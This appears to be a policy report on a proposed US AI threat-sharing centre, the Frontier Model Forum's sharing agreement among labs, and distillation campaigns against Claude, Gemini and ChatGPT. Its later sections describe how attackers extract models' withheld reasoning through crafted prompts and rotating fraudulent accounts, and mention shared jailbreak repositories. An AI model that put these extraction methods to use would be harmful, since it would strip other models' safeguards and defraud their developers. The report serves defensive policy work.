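# The proposed AI information sharing and analysis center and threat sharing among frontier AI developers

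## What threat-sharing bodies do and what AI developers could share

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a body through which companies in one industry warn each other about attacks. Its members usually own it. American banks, power companies and telecommunications firms have run ISACs since about 2000, and in July 2025 the federal government proposed an AI-ISAC, to be led by the Department of Homeland Security. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers or labs, already had their own arrangement. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by large AI developers, signed an agreement to share threat information with one another. According to the Forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers threats, vulnerabilities and capability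 advances specific to frontier AI.

### A warning from outside

In May 2024, OpenAI received a tip that another organization's security team had seen a hacking group send malicious emails to OpenAI employees at their work and private addresses. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the group, which OpenAI suspects is based in China, posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support and attached a file named "some problems.zip". Opening the file would have displayed a list of error messages and started a program in the background that let the attackers run commands on the machine, take screenshots and copy data.

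OpenAI's security staff contacted the people they thought the group had targeted, and found that existing filters had kept the emails out of the company's inboxes. They then examined the infrastructure behind the campaign and traced it to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that the group was using to research software flaws and debug code. OpenAI shut the accounts down.

Other labs had reason to want the same tip. The email security company Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in the May 2024 emails, all of them apparently connected to one leading American AI organization. But Proofpoint's *Artificial Sweetener* described a campaign against AI work in universities, private industry and government. A lab that hears about the fake support request can search its own mail for it the same day.

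Attackers sometimes use one company's name to target people outside that company. In October 2026, Stan reported in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* that a China-aligned group had impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to target AI policy experts. The group wanted access to the experts' cloud accounts, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*. Anthropic's own filters would have had little chance of catching emails sent between people outside the company, so it needed someone else to report them.

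### Where ISACs come from and who runs them

The model dates from May 22, 1998, when the Clinton White House issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, on protecting critical infrastructure such as banking, electric power, water and telecommunications. Clinton expanded an FBI office into a national warning center and told officials to "strongly encourage" infrastructure owners and operators to create a center of their own. The directive refers to a single center, and industry would decide its design and functions in consultation with the government. The center could gather reports from companies, remove sensitive details, and pass the results to both industry and the FBI's center. It could also pass government warnings to companies.

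Clinton's model was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a body with deep technical expertise that keeps baseline statistics and has no regulatory or law enforcement role. The last condition matters because a company that reports a breach of its systems to a regulator may be supplying evidence for a case against itself. The directive also ordered studies of liability and of legal obstacles to sharing. Congress returned to these concerns in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which gives legal protection to companies that share cyber threat data.

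The government went on to ask each sector to set up its own center. The first ISACs opened in 1999. In early 2000 an existing body, the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications, took on the role for its industry, according to NSTAC, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications. Nineteen technology companies announced the IT-ISAC in January 2001. It was the fourth ISAC, after those for banking and finance, telecommunications and electric power, according to Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001). The centers formed the National Council of ISACs in 2003 to coordinate among themselves, and it now has 28 member organizations.

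Most ISACs are non-profits established by infrastructure owners and operators, and most run a 24-hour warning desk, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. Members govern them. The Center for Internet Security's *What Is an ISAC?* describes ISACs as private by design and names only one that received annual funding from Congress in the past, the center that served state and local governments and election offices. The others have relied mainly on payments from members. An AI-ISAC under a federal department would therefore differ from most ISACs, at least in who leads it.

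The existing centers already cover some AI threats. IT-ISAC reported in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a response to the 2025 proposal, that it has dedicated forums on AI-related threats and often sends its members intelligence about them. Both mostly concern attackers who use AI against ordinary companies, a topic that overlaps only partly with attacks on the labs and their models.

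### How an alert travels

The 2016 *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, published by the US standards agency NIST, uses scenarios to illustrate how sharing works. In one, a government's hackers spend several months sending malicious emails to companies in a single industry. One company notices an attack and posts threat indicators, the technical signs of an attack, on the members' forum. These are the sender's address, a copy of the malicious program and the internet addresses that the program contacts for instructions. A second member with better malware analysts examines the program, identifies more of the attackers' network and posts its findings. The other members can then block addresses that they would not have discovered alone.

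Besides running a forum, a central analyst can process the information it receives and pass it on. In another of NIST's scenarios, the federal response team US-CERT, whose work the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now does, learns from several sources that a foreign group is attacking aviation companies. It gives the targets a first batch of indicators. Some of them find the attackers and send back new indicators, which US-CERT passes to other firms after removing the contributors' names. Analysts at an ISAC similarly check reports, add the context a reader needs to act on them, and compare them with other members' reports that may concern the same attacker.

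Removing the victim's name makes companies more willing to contribute, since they risk less embarrassment. But NIST notes that readers have less confidence in a source they cannot identify, and cannot tell whether two anonymous reports come from two victims or one. Anonymity may also give frontier developers little protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies in its pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a group that small, a few technical details about the model under attack may identify the victim.

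Before an alert goes out, its source decides how widely it may be shared. The labels for this usually come from the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a standard maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals to whom the source gave it, such as the people in a meeting |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
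| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organization who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share more widely must get the source's explicit permission. The difference between the two AMBER labels could matter to labs, because FIRST defines clients as anyone who receives cybersecurity services from an organization. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell such services, so a lab that wants its warning to stay inside those companies must label it AMBER+STRICT. The labels work only as long as members trust each other to respect them, and they are not a formal classification scheme.

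A written alert is good enough for people, but NIST recommends standard machine-readable formats when a firewall should block an address within seconds. It also warns that high volumes of shared information can overwhelm a recipient who lacks the staff and tools to process it.

### Sharing, reporting and disclosure

Suppose an intruder enters a lab's network through an unknown flaw in widely used software. The lab can warn other labs about the intruder's addresses and methods so they know what to look for, which is voluntary threat sharing. It may also have to tell a government body what happened, because a law requires companies to report incidents of that severity. This is mandatory incident reporting. Finally, the lab can tell the software's maker about the flaw in private, so that the maker has time to fix it before anyone publishes the details. This is known as coordinated disclosure.

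The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief makes similar distinctions, but its third category is incident response (containing an attack and recovering from it) rather than disclosure. The brief describes sharing as continuous, multidirectional and heavily dependent on trust, whereas reporting is what a company does when it notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum thinks voluntary channels are better suited to near misses and early warning signs, which often fall below the threshold for a report.

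The Forum's main worry is that voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting could become entangled. If taking part in a sharing group can trigger a duty to report, companies will limit what they tell the group. The Forum's funders are the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in the narrow definitions of an incident that it prefers. Still, Clinton used the same reasoning about deterrence in 1998, when he proposed a center without regulatory powers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine cases from safety-critical industries, also treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices, and it compares systems under regulators with systems under agencies that do not regulate.

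That same week, the Frontier Model Forum told a NIST workshop that it plays no part in mandatory reporting. This separation helps members speak candidly, but it gives outsiders little information. The Future of Life Institute (2025) assessed the companies' practices and found that the details of how the Forum's agreement worked and how members used it were unclear.

### What a frontier developer could share

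Threat indicators are the simplest information to share. A lab can pass on internet addresses, file fingerprints or account patterns, and security teams at other labs, cloud companies and email providers can immediately search for them. After OpenAI disabled the accounts of a network of hackers affiliated with China, it gave the relevant indicators to industry partners. Indicators are limited, however, because attackers can easily replace an address or alter a file.

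Tactics and techniques, the ways an attacker works, change more slowly. SweetSpecter's operators asked ChatGPT for attachment names that filters would not block and for variations on a fake job-recruitment message. OpenAI sorted these requests into categories that Microsoft had proposed for MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' behavior. Descriptions of these methods help people who write detection rules, train staff or plan a network's defenses. They take more effort to use than a list of addresses because someone has to turn each description into something a machine or an employee can recognize.

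Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to bypass its safeguards. Teams that train and test models at other developers can try a shared jailbreak on their own systems, but an ordinary company's security department could do little with it. When a jailbreak works on several models, sharing it with the other developers also discloses a flaw in their own products. In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that its members had exchanged repositories of jailbreaks.

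Labs could also share what they know about distillation attacks, in which a rival collects large numbers of answers from a company's model, against the company's terms, and trains its own model on them. The evidence comes from customer account data, such as shared payment details or thousands of similar prompts from accounts that appear unrelated. Teams that enforce account rules at other labs would want this evidence because a customer banned by one lab can sign up with another. But lawyers are likely to scrutinize this kind of sharing because it gives competitors information about a lab's customers.

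Insider cases would go to different staff, those who hire and vet employees. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm (Fortune, 2024). *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that people using false identities have tried to get jobs there and that it expects more of them. An impostor whom one lab rejects may well apply to another. An employee with the right access could be more useful to a spy than any malicious email, because a lab's most valuable secret is its model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Accusations against named people are hard to circulate, so labs might find it easier to share the pattern of a false application than the applicant's name.

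AI developers could share information about dangerous capabilities, which have no counterpart in banks' threat alerts because the hazard is in the developer's own product. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives examples related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. If one lab discovers and reports that its new model can help with a step in making a pathogen, other labs can test their models for the same ability, and government biosecurity specialists can prepare for it. But sharing the discovery also reveals to competitors how advanced an unreleased model is.

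### The argument for a sharing body

The case for any such body, public or private, rests on four premises:

1. Firms join.
2. They contribute what matters, and do not merely read what others send.
3. The information reaches someone who can act on it in time.
4. Acting on it changes the outcome.

The benefit depends on all four holding. If each independently had a four-in-five chance of holding, the chance that all four hold would be about two in five.

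The SweetSpecter case gives the argument only limited support. OpenAI got the tip directly from another organization, so a new center would have to improve on the informal sharing that security teams already do. OpenAI's filters had also blocked the emails to its corporate inboxes without the tip. The tip did lead the company to the group's ChatGPT accounts, but by OpenAI's own assessment those accounts had given the attackers nothing that they could not have found in public sources. NIST's scenarios include a stronger example, in which a retailer keeps quiet about how criminals stole its customers' card numbers and several other retailers fall to the same method within weeks. But NIST wrote that story to illustrate the benefits of sharing, so it is not evidence for them.

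Later sections test the four premises against the record of earlier sharing bodies. The hardest test of the fourth is state attackers, the hacking and espionage groups that governments run or direct, because they have money, patience and access to software flaws that no defender yet knows about.

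## The proposal for an AI information sharing and analysis center

The proposal for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) comes from one sentence in *America's AI Action Plan*, a national strategy that the Trump administration released on July 23, 2025. The plan recommends that the Department of Homeland Security establish and lead the center in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from within the White House. The center would help spread "AI-security threat information and intelligence across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors".

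The sentence sets no deadline or budget. It is a recommendation to federal agencies, not a law or an executive order, and it does not require any company to join the center or send it anything.

### The recommendations around it

The plan makes two other recommendations alongside the AI-ISAC, both about information the government gives to companies. Homeland Security is to issue and maintain guidance on how companies should fix and respond to AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats. Federal agencies that know of vulnerabilities in AI systems are to share them with the private sector "as appropriate". The White House wanted agencies to use existing channels for this sharing, so the AI-ISAC might not be involved.

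Other recommendations cover incident response. NIST, which houses CAISI, is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in response teams' standards, procedures and equipment, such as "fly-away kits" of portable gear that teams carry to a victim's site. CISA is to revise its incident response playbooks so that an agency's head of information security consults the agency's chief AI officer, its privacy officials and CAISI. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence are to encourage "responsible sharing" of AI vulnerability information under an existing executive order on cybersecurity.

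The plan's most direct offer of help to frontier developers is in a different chapter and does not mention an ISAC. The White House recommended that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading American AI developers to protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other security risks. Janet Egan welcomed this recommendation in the annotated edition of *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. She argued that private companies lack the threat intelligence they need to act against sophisticated adversaries, and that the support should extend to the owners and operators of data centers. She added that mandatory requirements might eventually be necessary.

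The plan therefore covers the labs' own security in a separate recommendation and lists the AI-ISAC among measures to protect infrastructure operators. The Department of Homeland Security could use one center for both purposes, but the plan does not require it to.

### What the text leaves open

In its biosecurity recommendations, the White House called for a mechanism through which companies that make DNA and RNA to order could share data to screen for fraudulent or malicious customers. Its sentence on the AI-ISAC is less exact and leaves open who would participate and what the shared data would be used for.

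The plan's largest gap is that it does not clearly say who the center's members would be. Read literally, "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors" describes a center for banks, hospitals and utilities. In November 2025, CNAS (2025) recommended that the center also include AI industry representatives, which would have been unnecessary if the plan had clearly included them. Yet by February 2026, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive described it as a center "for the AI industry".

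Part of the difficulty is that AI is not one of the government's official infrastructure sectors. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered a report that urged the government to make it one, with CISA as the lead agency. Labs may still count as part of the information technology sector, which has its own ISAC. But Cybersecurity Dive pointed out when the plan appeared that the AI-ISAC would be the first center organized around a technology. Its membership would be harder to define than that of the banks' ISAC, because almost any large organization that uses AI could claim a place.

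Ownership is also unclear, because Homeland Security could "lead" the center in several ways. It could staff the center itself, pay a non-profit to run it, or bring companies together and let them own it, as the members of most ISACs do. The choice determines whether a federal official or another company's analyst is the first to read a lab's sensitive warning.

The plan also does not settle who would pay for the center. Most ISACs depend on fees from their members. Frontier developers could easily afford the fees, but many infrastructure owners could not, and the White House wrote that many of these owners have limited financial resources. A center that relied on fees would probably attract large technology companies and lose small utilities. Federal money would let the utilities join, but the center would then depend on Congress to renew the funding.

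The last gap is whether the center would share classified information. The plan refers to "intelligence", but that may not mean classified material, because security companies use "threat intelligence" for any analyzed information about attackers. If Egan is right about what companies lack, classified briefings could be the most valuable thing a government-led center offers, since labs cannot get them from one another. But only employees with security clearances could attend, and they might not be allowed to tell the colleagues who would have to change a filter or close an account.

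### Attacks on AI or attacks made with AI

"AI-security threat information" could mean information about attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, or both. The plan's introduction to the recommendation supports either interpretation. It first describes AI as a tool for attackers and defenders that will become more useful as models get better at writing software. It then covers the danger that attackers will interfere with the AI systems that infrastructure operators use, for example through data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) or adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err).

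Readers of the plan have therefore disagreed about which threats the center would cover. IT-ISAC took the proposal to mean a center for "AI-driven threats", which suggests attacks made with AI. CyberScoop wrote of "AI-related threats", which could also include attacks on AI systems. Cybersecurity Dive expected the center to help agencies warn businesses about sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models, a list that includes both kinds of attack.

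The choice would matter a good deal to a frontier lab and a water utility, though in different ways.

A center that covered only attacks on AI systems could help a water utility that used a model to forecast demand or recommend how much chlorine to add. The utility would want to know if someone had tampered with the supplier's model, or if a certain pattern of sensor readings caused the model to give bad advice. Its operators could then return to manual control while the supplier worked on a repair. A utility that did not use AI in its operations would have little reason to read the alerts.

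An AI lab would have much more at stake in an AI information sharing and analysis center than a utility would, because the lab builds the systems under attack. It could learn from customers about flaws in its models, and from other labs about jailbreaks and attempts to steal model weights. But a warning about weight theft wouldn't help a utility, which has no weights to steal. A center that strictly interpreted its mandate to protect infrastructure sectors might leave out such warnings.

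If the center covered only attacks made with AI, a lab would mostly supply information, because it can see what its customers ask its models to do. CNAS (2026) described an attack that people only supervised and that Anthropic discovered through its own monitoring, and considered this a reason for AI companies and the government to share information. A lab in that position may know about an attack before some of the victims do. The benefit to the lab is less obvious. The best candidate is a tip from a victim that leads back to accounts on the lab's own service, as a 2024 tip to OpenAI about malicious emails did.

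This version of the center would be relevant to the water utility whether or not the utility used AI, because the alerts would contain addresses to block, software flaws to fix and descriptions of fraudulent messages. But the water industry already has an ISAC that can send such alerts, and an employee should treat a malicious email the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. The AI-ISAC would help the utility only if it sent information that the water ISAC lacked, such as early warnings from labs, or sent the same information sooner.

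A center that covered both subjects would not have to decide which attacks qualify. Real cases also often mix the two. The hackers in OpenAI's case sent malicious emails to its staff while using ChatGPT to research software flaws. But the center's members would need very different things. Sending the labs' jailbreaks to thousands of utilities, for example, would make a leak much more likely and help almost nobody. The center would probably need a small, closed group for the labs and a wider service for everyone else.

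The center's scope would also tend to grow. As more attackers use AI for routine work, "attacks made with AI" will include most attacks, and the center will cover the same threats as every other ISAC. IT-ISAC prefers that the government use the existing centers.

Some supporters also want the center to keep the government informed. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), welcomed the proposal as a step toward a "nervous system" for AI threats within the US government that would guide policy and crisis response. A utility might readily accept this purpose, but a lab would have more reason to hesitate, because a channel that exists to inform policymakers resembles incident reporting more than an exchange among peers.

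### CISA's January 2025 playbook

The government already had a procedure for exchanging some of this information. In January 2025, six months before the Action Plan, CISA released the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The JCDC, or Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, is the group through which CISA plans and coordinates cyber defense with companies and with American and foreign agencies.

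CISA asked the collaborative's partners to voluntarily share information about cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems. It told them which channels to use, which protections would apply to the information, and what the agency would do after receiving it. It also urged them to build the playbook into their own procedures for responding to incidents and sharing information, and to send feedback.

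The playbook answered several questions that the Action Plan later left open. CISA ran the arrangement, organizations could apply to join the collaborative, and the material to share was fairly clear. A company that found an attacker tampering with its model would have known that the playbook applied, but it would have been less sure about a criminal using an ordinary chatbot to write fraudulent emails, which is not an attack on the AI system. CISA's announcement did not entirely remove this doubt, because it also described the aim as protecting organizations from "emerging AI threats".

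The Action Plan's sentence on the AI-ISAC does not mention this playbook. (The CISA playbooks in the plan's section on incident response are different documents, which federal agencies follow when responding to their own incidents.) The White House therefore never explained what a new center would do that the collaborative could not. An ISAC might have its own analysts and a membership chosen for its interest in AI, whereas the playbook added a procedure to a group that deals with all kinds of cyber threats. Companies might also speak more freely in a body they partly controlled, though that would depend on how Homeland Security chose to lead it.

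### What has happened since

In early February 2026, more than six months after the Action Plan, officials were still choosing a design for the center. Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters on February 3 that the proposal was "a pre-decisional memo right now", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He was speaking at a conference of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. He said the memo contained "a couple of different options" and that he knew of no timeline for a launch. He considered the balance between government and industry leadership the most important thing to get right.

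Andersen also worried about duplication, though the two reports of his remarks differ. Nextgov reported that the government did not want to create something too similar to what private companies might already have. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the government wanted to design the center well enough that the industry would not feel a need to set up "a separate, parallel group" later. Such a group already existed, because the members of the Frontier Model Forum had signed their own sharing agreement eleven months earlier. The AI-ISAC would therefore have to offer something that its members could not already get from each other.

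CISA had other work under way that could affect the center. Andersen said the agency was replacing the framework under which the government had met with infrastructure companies since 2006. The new framework would allow working groups on particular topics and give a voice to operators that had no clear place in the old one. Andersen's examples were undersea cables and operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery. AI would also suit a working group, which CISA could probably set up more easily than an ISAC. The agency was also trying to refill its depleted staff.

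At the same conference, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross announced that his office was writing an AI security policy framework, but gave no completion date (Washington Technology, *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework*, 2026). The framework was separate from the AI-ISAC, although his office is one of the center's two designated collaborators. It was meant to build security into the AI technology that American companies sell.

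There has been some visible progress on the plan's neighboring recommendations. On May 14, 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented early work by NIST and CAISI on the recommendations for incident response in *AI Incident Management: Sketching the Problem Space*.

Meanwhile, the White House gave related jobs to other parts of the government. President Trump turned to the Treasury, the National Cyber Director, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency for the collaboration that became Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse launched in July 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that CISA was also absent from public discussion of the White House AI task force formed in October. On November 12 that task force discussed how to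 encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). An AI-ISAC that covered attacks made with AI would be an obvious place to send them.

There is no public sign that the AI-ISAC had opened by early December 2026. The last official statement on its status appears to be Andersen's, from February 3. Officials may have kept working on the memo in private or set it aside as the newer channels developed.

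## The Frontier Model Forum agreement and other sharing among developers

While CISA was weighing designs for the AI-ISAC, six large American developers were already sharing threat information through the Frontier Model Forum. In July 2023, the Forum's founders gave it the job of setting up trusted channels for this. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections of a sharing agreement, and announced on March 28, 2025 that every member had signed it.

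That year the Forum also experimented with drawing attention to material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic released several jailbreaks and OpenAI released threat reports, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

The signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's executive director called the arrangement a "side agreement" in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which suggests that a company could belong to the Forum without taking part, though none has done so yet.

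### What members may share

The agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The information must be about something unique to frontier AI, and the Forum wants it to help manage major risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum has not published rulings on borderline cases, but its definitions make some cases easy to classify.

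Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise the safety, security or intended functioning of a frontier model. A lab could share a jailbreak that got several companies' models to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. A flaw in the lab's video-conferencing software would not qualify, however serious, because any company might use the same software.

The agreement defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a frontier model or to manipulate one. It would cover the internet addresses of hackers trying to reach a lab's model weights. It probably wouldn't cover a criminal who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails to a bank's customers, because the model is the criminal's tool and not the target. The agreement therefore mainly covers attacks on AI, whereas the AI-ISAC might also cover attacks made with AI. The Forum may apply the definition loosely, though, since the OpenAI reports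 in its early briefings were largely about people who misuse ChatGPT.

Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A lab would have something to share if its tests showed that a new model could break into a well-defended network without human help, but not if they showed that the model wrote better advertising copy or cost half as much to run. Competitors would value that commercial information, which is one reason the agreement also controls how they use the information they receive.

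### What members may do with it

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a list of nine purposes, all related to safety or security, for which members may use shared information. A member that receives a jailbreak can test its own models with it, or generate synthetic examples and train a model to refuse them. It can use a report about an attacker to improve its detection systems or prepare a response plan. But it can't use a report about a rival's dangerous new capability to plan a product.

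That restriction would be hard to enforce. Research managers who learn what a rival's unreleased model can do will take it into account when they decide what to build next, and nobody outside the company would see the effect. Limiting the subjects that members may discuss probably gives more protection than limiting how they use what they learn, because information that a competitor never receives can't influence its decisions.

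The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other. Its public documents don't include the agreement or describe the technology, and they don't specify who at each company can read a report, whether a contributor can stay anonymous, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules on use. The members presumably know the answers, but a developer outside the Forum can't tell what it would be agreeing to, and the officials designing the AI-ISAC can't reuse the terms unless the Forum shows them privately.

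### What the Forum has reported

In February 2026, almost a year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information in the categories the agreement covers. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and repositories of jailbreaks. A repository is more useful than a single jailbreak because a lab can run the whole collection against each new model before release to check whether attacks it blocked in the last model work again.

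The most concrete product so far is guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing the answers. The Forum used shared information to develop both. Dual-use prompts, such as a question about how to exploit a known software flaw, could come from either a legitimate professional or an attacker. Common guidance is valuable because a user refused by one company's model can ask another's.

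The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to set up more channels with industry and governments. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement and named the same six participants.

In testimony to the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity on June 4, 2026, Chris Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He also wanted the government to clarify when it might have to publicly disclose sensitive information that companies give it voluntarily.

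Meserole advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels", because building on trusted relationships would be faster. He counted the established ISACs, the Forum's agreement and many developers' direct links with CAISI among the existing channels. His advice is an argument against a new AI-ISAC, but he heads the Forum, whose agreement a new center might compete with.

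The Frontier Model Forum has described the kinds of information that members share, but it does not appear to have published any figures. Its information-sharing page lists three updates, from March 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. None gives the number of reports, the time a report took to reach other members, or a measured result. The May brief mentions "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but does not describe any.

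Some of this secrecy is justified, since a public description of a working jailbreak would help attackers. But publishing the yearly number of reports or the typical delay would give attackers very little. Without these figures, outsiders know that six companies joined and that they share something, but not whether all six contribute or how many reports they exchange.

### How distillation attacks work

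There is much more public evidence about distillation attacks, which members now share information on. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Google researchers first developed a form of it in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), who testified to the Senate about the practice in April. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. An attacker distills another company's model, usually through accounts that hide who is asking.

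Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most useful to an attacker because they show the student how to reach a solution. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from users, so attackers try to get it in other ways. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an attacker may ask for step-by-step reasoning on hard science problems, submit a draft chain of reasoning for the model to correct, or ask the model to grade other answers and explain its criteria in detail.

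All of these requests have innocent uses. A teacher, for example, might want a model to grade an essay and explain the grade. This makes detection difficult, because it may be impossible to tell a person's purpose from a single prompt.

The Forum treats distillation as a safety problem because a student model can gain its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. For example, a student trained on a model's coding answers may learn to write attack software without learning to refuse harmful requests. Distillation also lets a competitor catch up for much less money, so the labs' safety and commercial motives are hard to separate.

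### What the labs reported in 2026

Google and OpenAI both raised the issue on February 12. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributed such attacks to private companies and researchers around the world and did not name a Chinese developer.

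In a memo to the House committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American labs, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had found new methods designed to evade its defenses.

Anthropic published the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on February 23. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

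| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the campaign targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents and tool use |

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, but their number is a poor measure of the damage. In some of its prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and each reply could serve as a training example.

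Anthropic identified the developers through internet addresses, infrastructure and data attached to the requests. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

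Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through proxy services that resell it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic reported the largest campaign in June, when it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used fake accounts to extract Claude's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Citing the company's letter, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities* (2026) reported that the campaign ran from April 22 to June 5 and involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might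 have, which helps explain why so much traffic could pass for normal use. The true figure was probably higher for accounts that lasted only part of the 45 days.

On September 30, OpenAI reported another campaign, which it had first observed in early July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated exchanges with the models to extract reasoning that OpenAI normally withholds. They didn't break into a database or defeat its encryption.

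These claims come from the companies themselves, which have interests at stake. Anthropic, for example, used its findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that Tian Feng, a Chinese industry expert, dismissed the accusation against Alibaba as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Tian is right that distillation is common, but this doesn't answer the charge that the developers used fraudulent accounts.

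In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) backed the labs in a joint advisory, accusing the four developers that Anthropic had named, along with StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting data from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. Some details look careless. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may also have relied partly on the labs' own data, in which case their advisory isn't fully independent evidence.

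### Why this threat suits sharing

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. Distillation fits the agreement's definition of a threat if unauthorized access includes access through fake accounts, which seems a fair reading.

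The main reason to share information is that each lab sees only part of a campaign. Suppose a proxy service opens 90 accounts with the same few payment cards and spreads them evenly across three labs. Each lab sees 30 accounts, which could belong to a small company or a university class. If the labs share what they see, they find 90 accounts using the same cards and asking similar questions, and an innocent explanation becomes much less likely. The NSA, CISA and the FBI found that Chinese developers divide their requests among providers so that no single provider can detect the whole operation.

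A lab that blocks abuse on its own may also push it to other labs. The agencies describe software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. A warning lets the other labs start looking for the traffic before it arrives, and they can use the warning with little adaptation because they all sell access in similar ways and keep similar records.

Distillation also takes longer than an attack with a stolen password, which can do damage in minutes. Alibaba's campaign lasted more than six weeks, so a warning that took several days to arrive could still have been useful. Descriptions of how the accounts behave should stay useful longer than lists of accounts, because the proxy services keep replacing the accounts.

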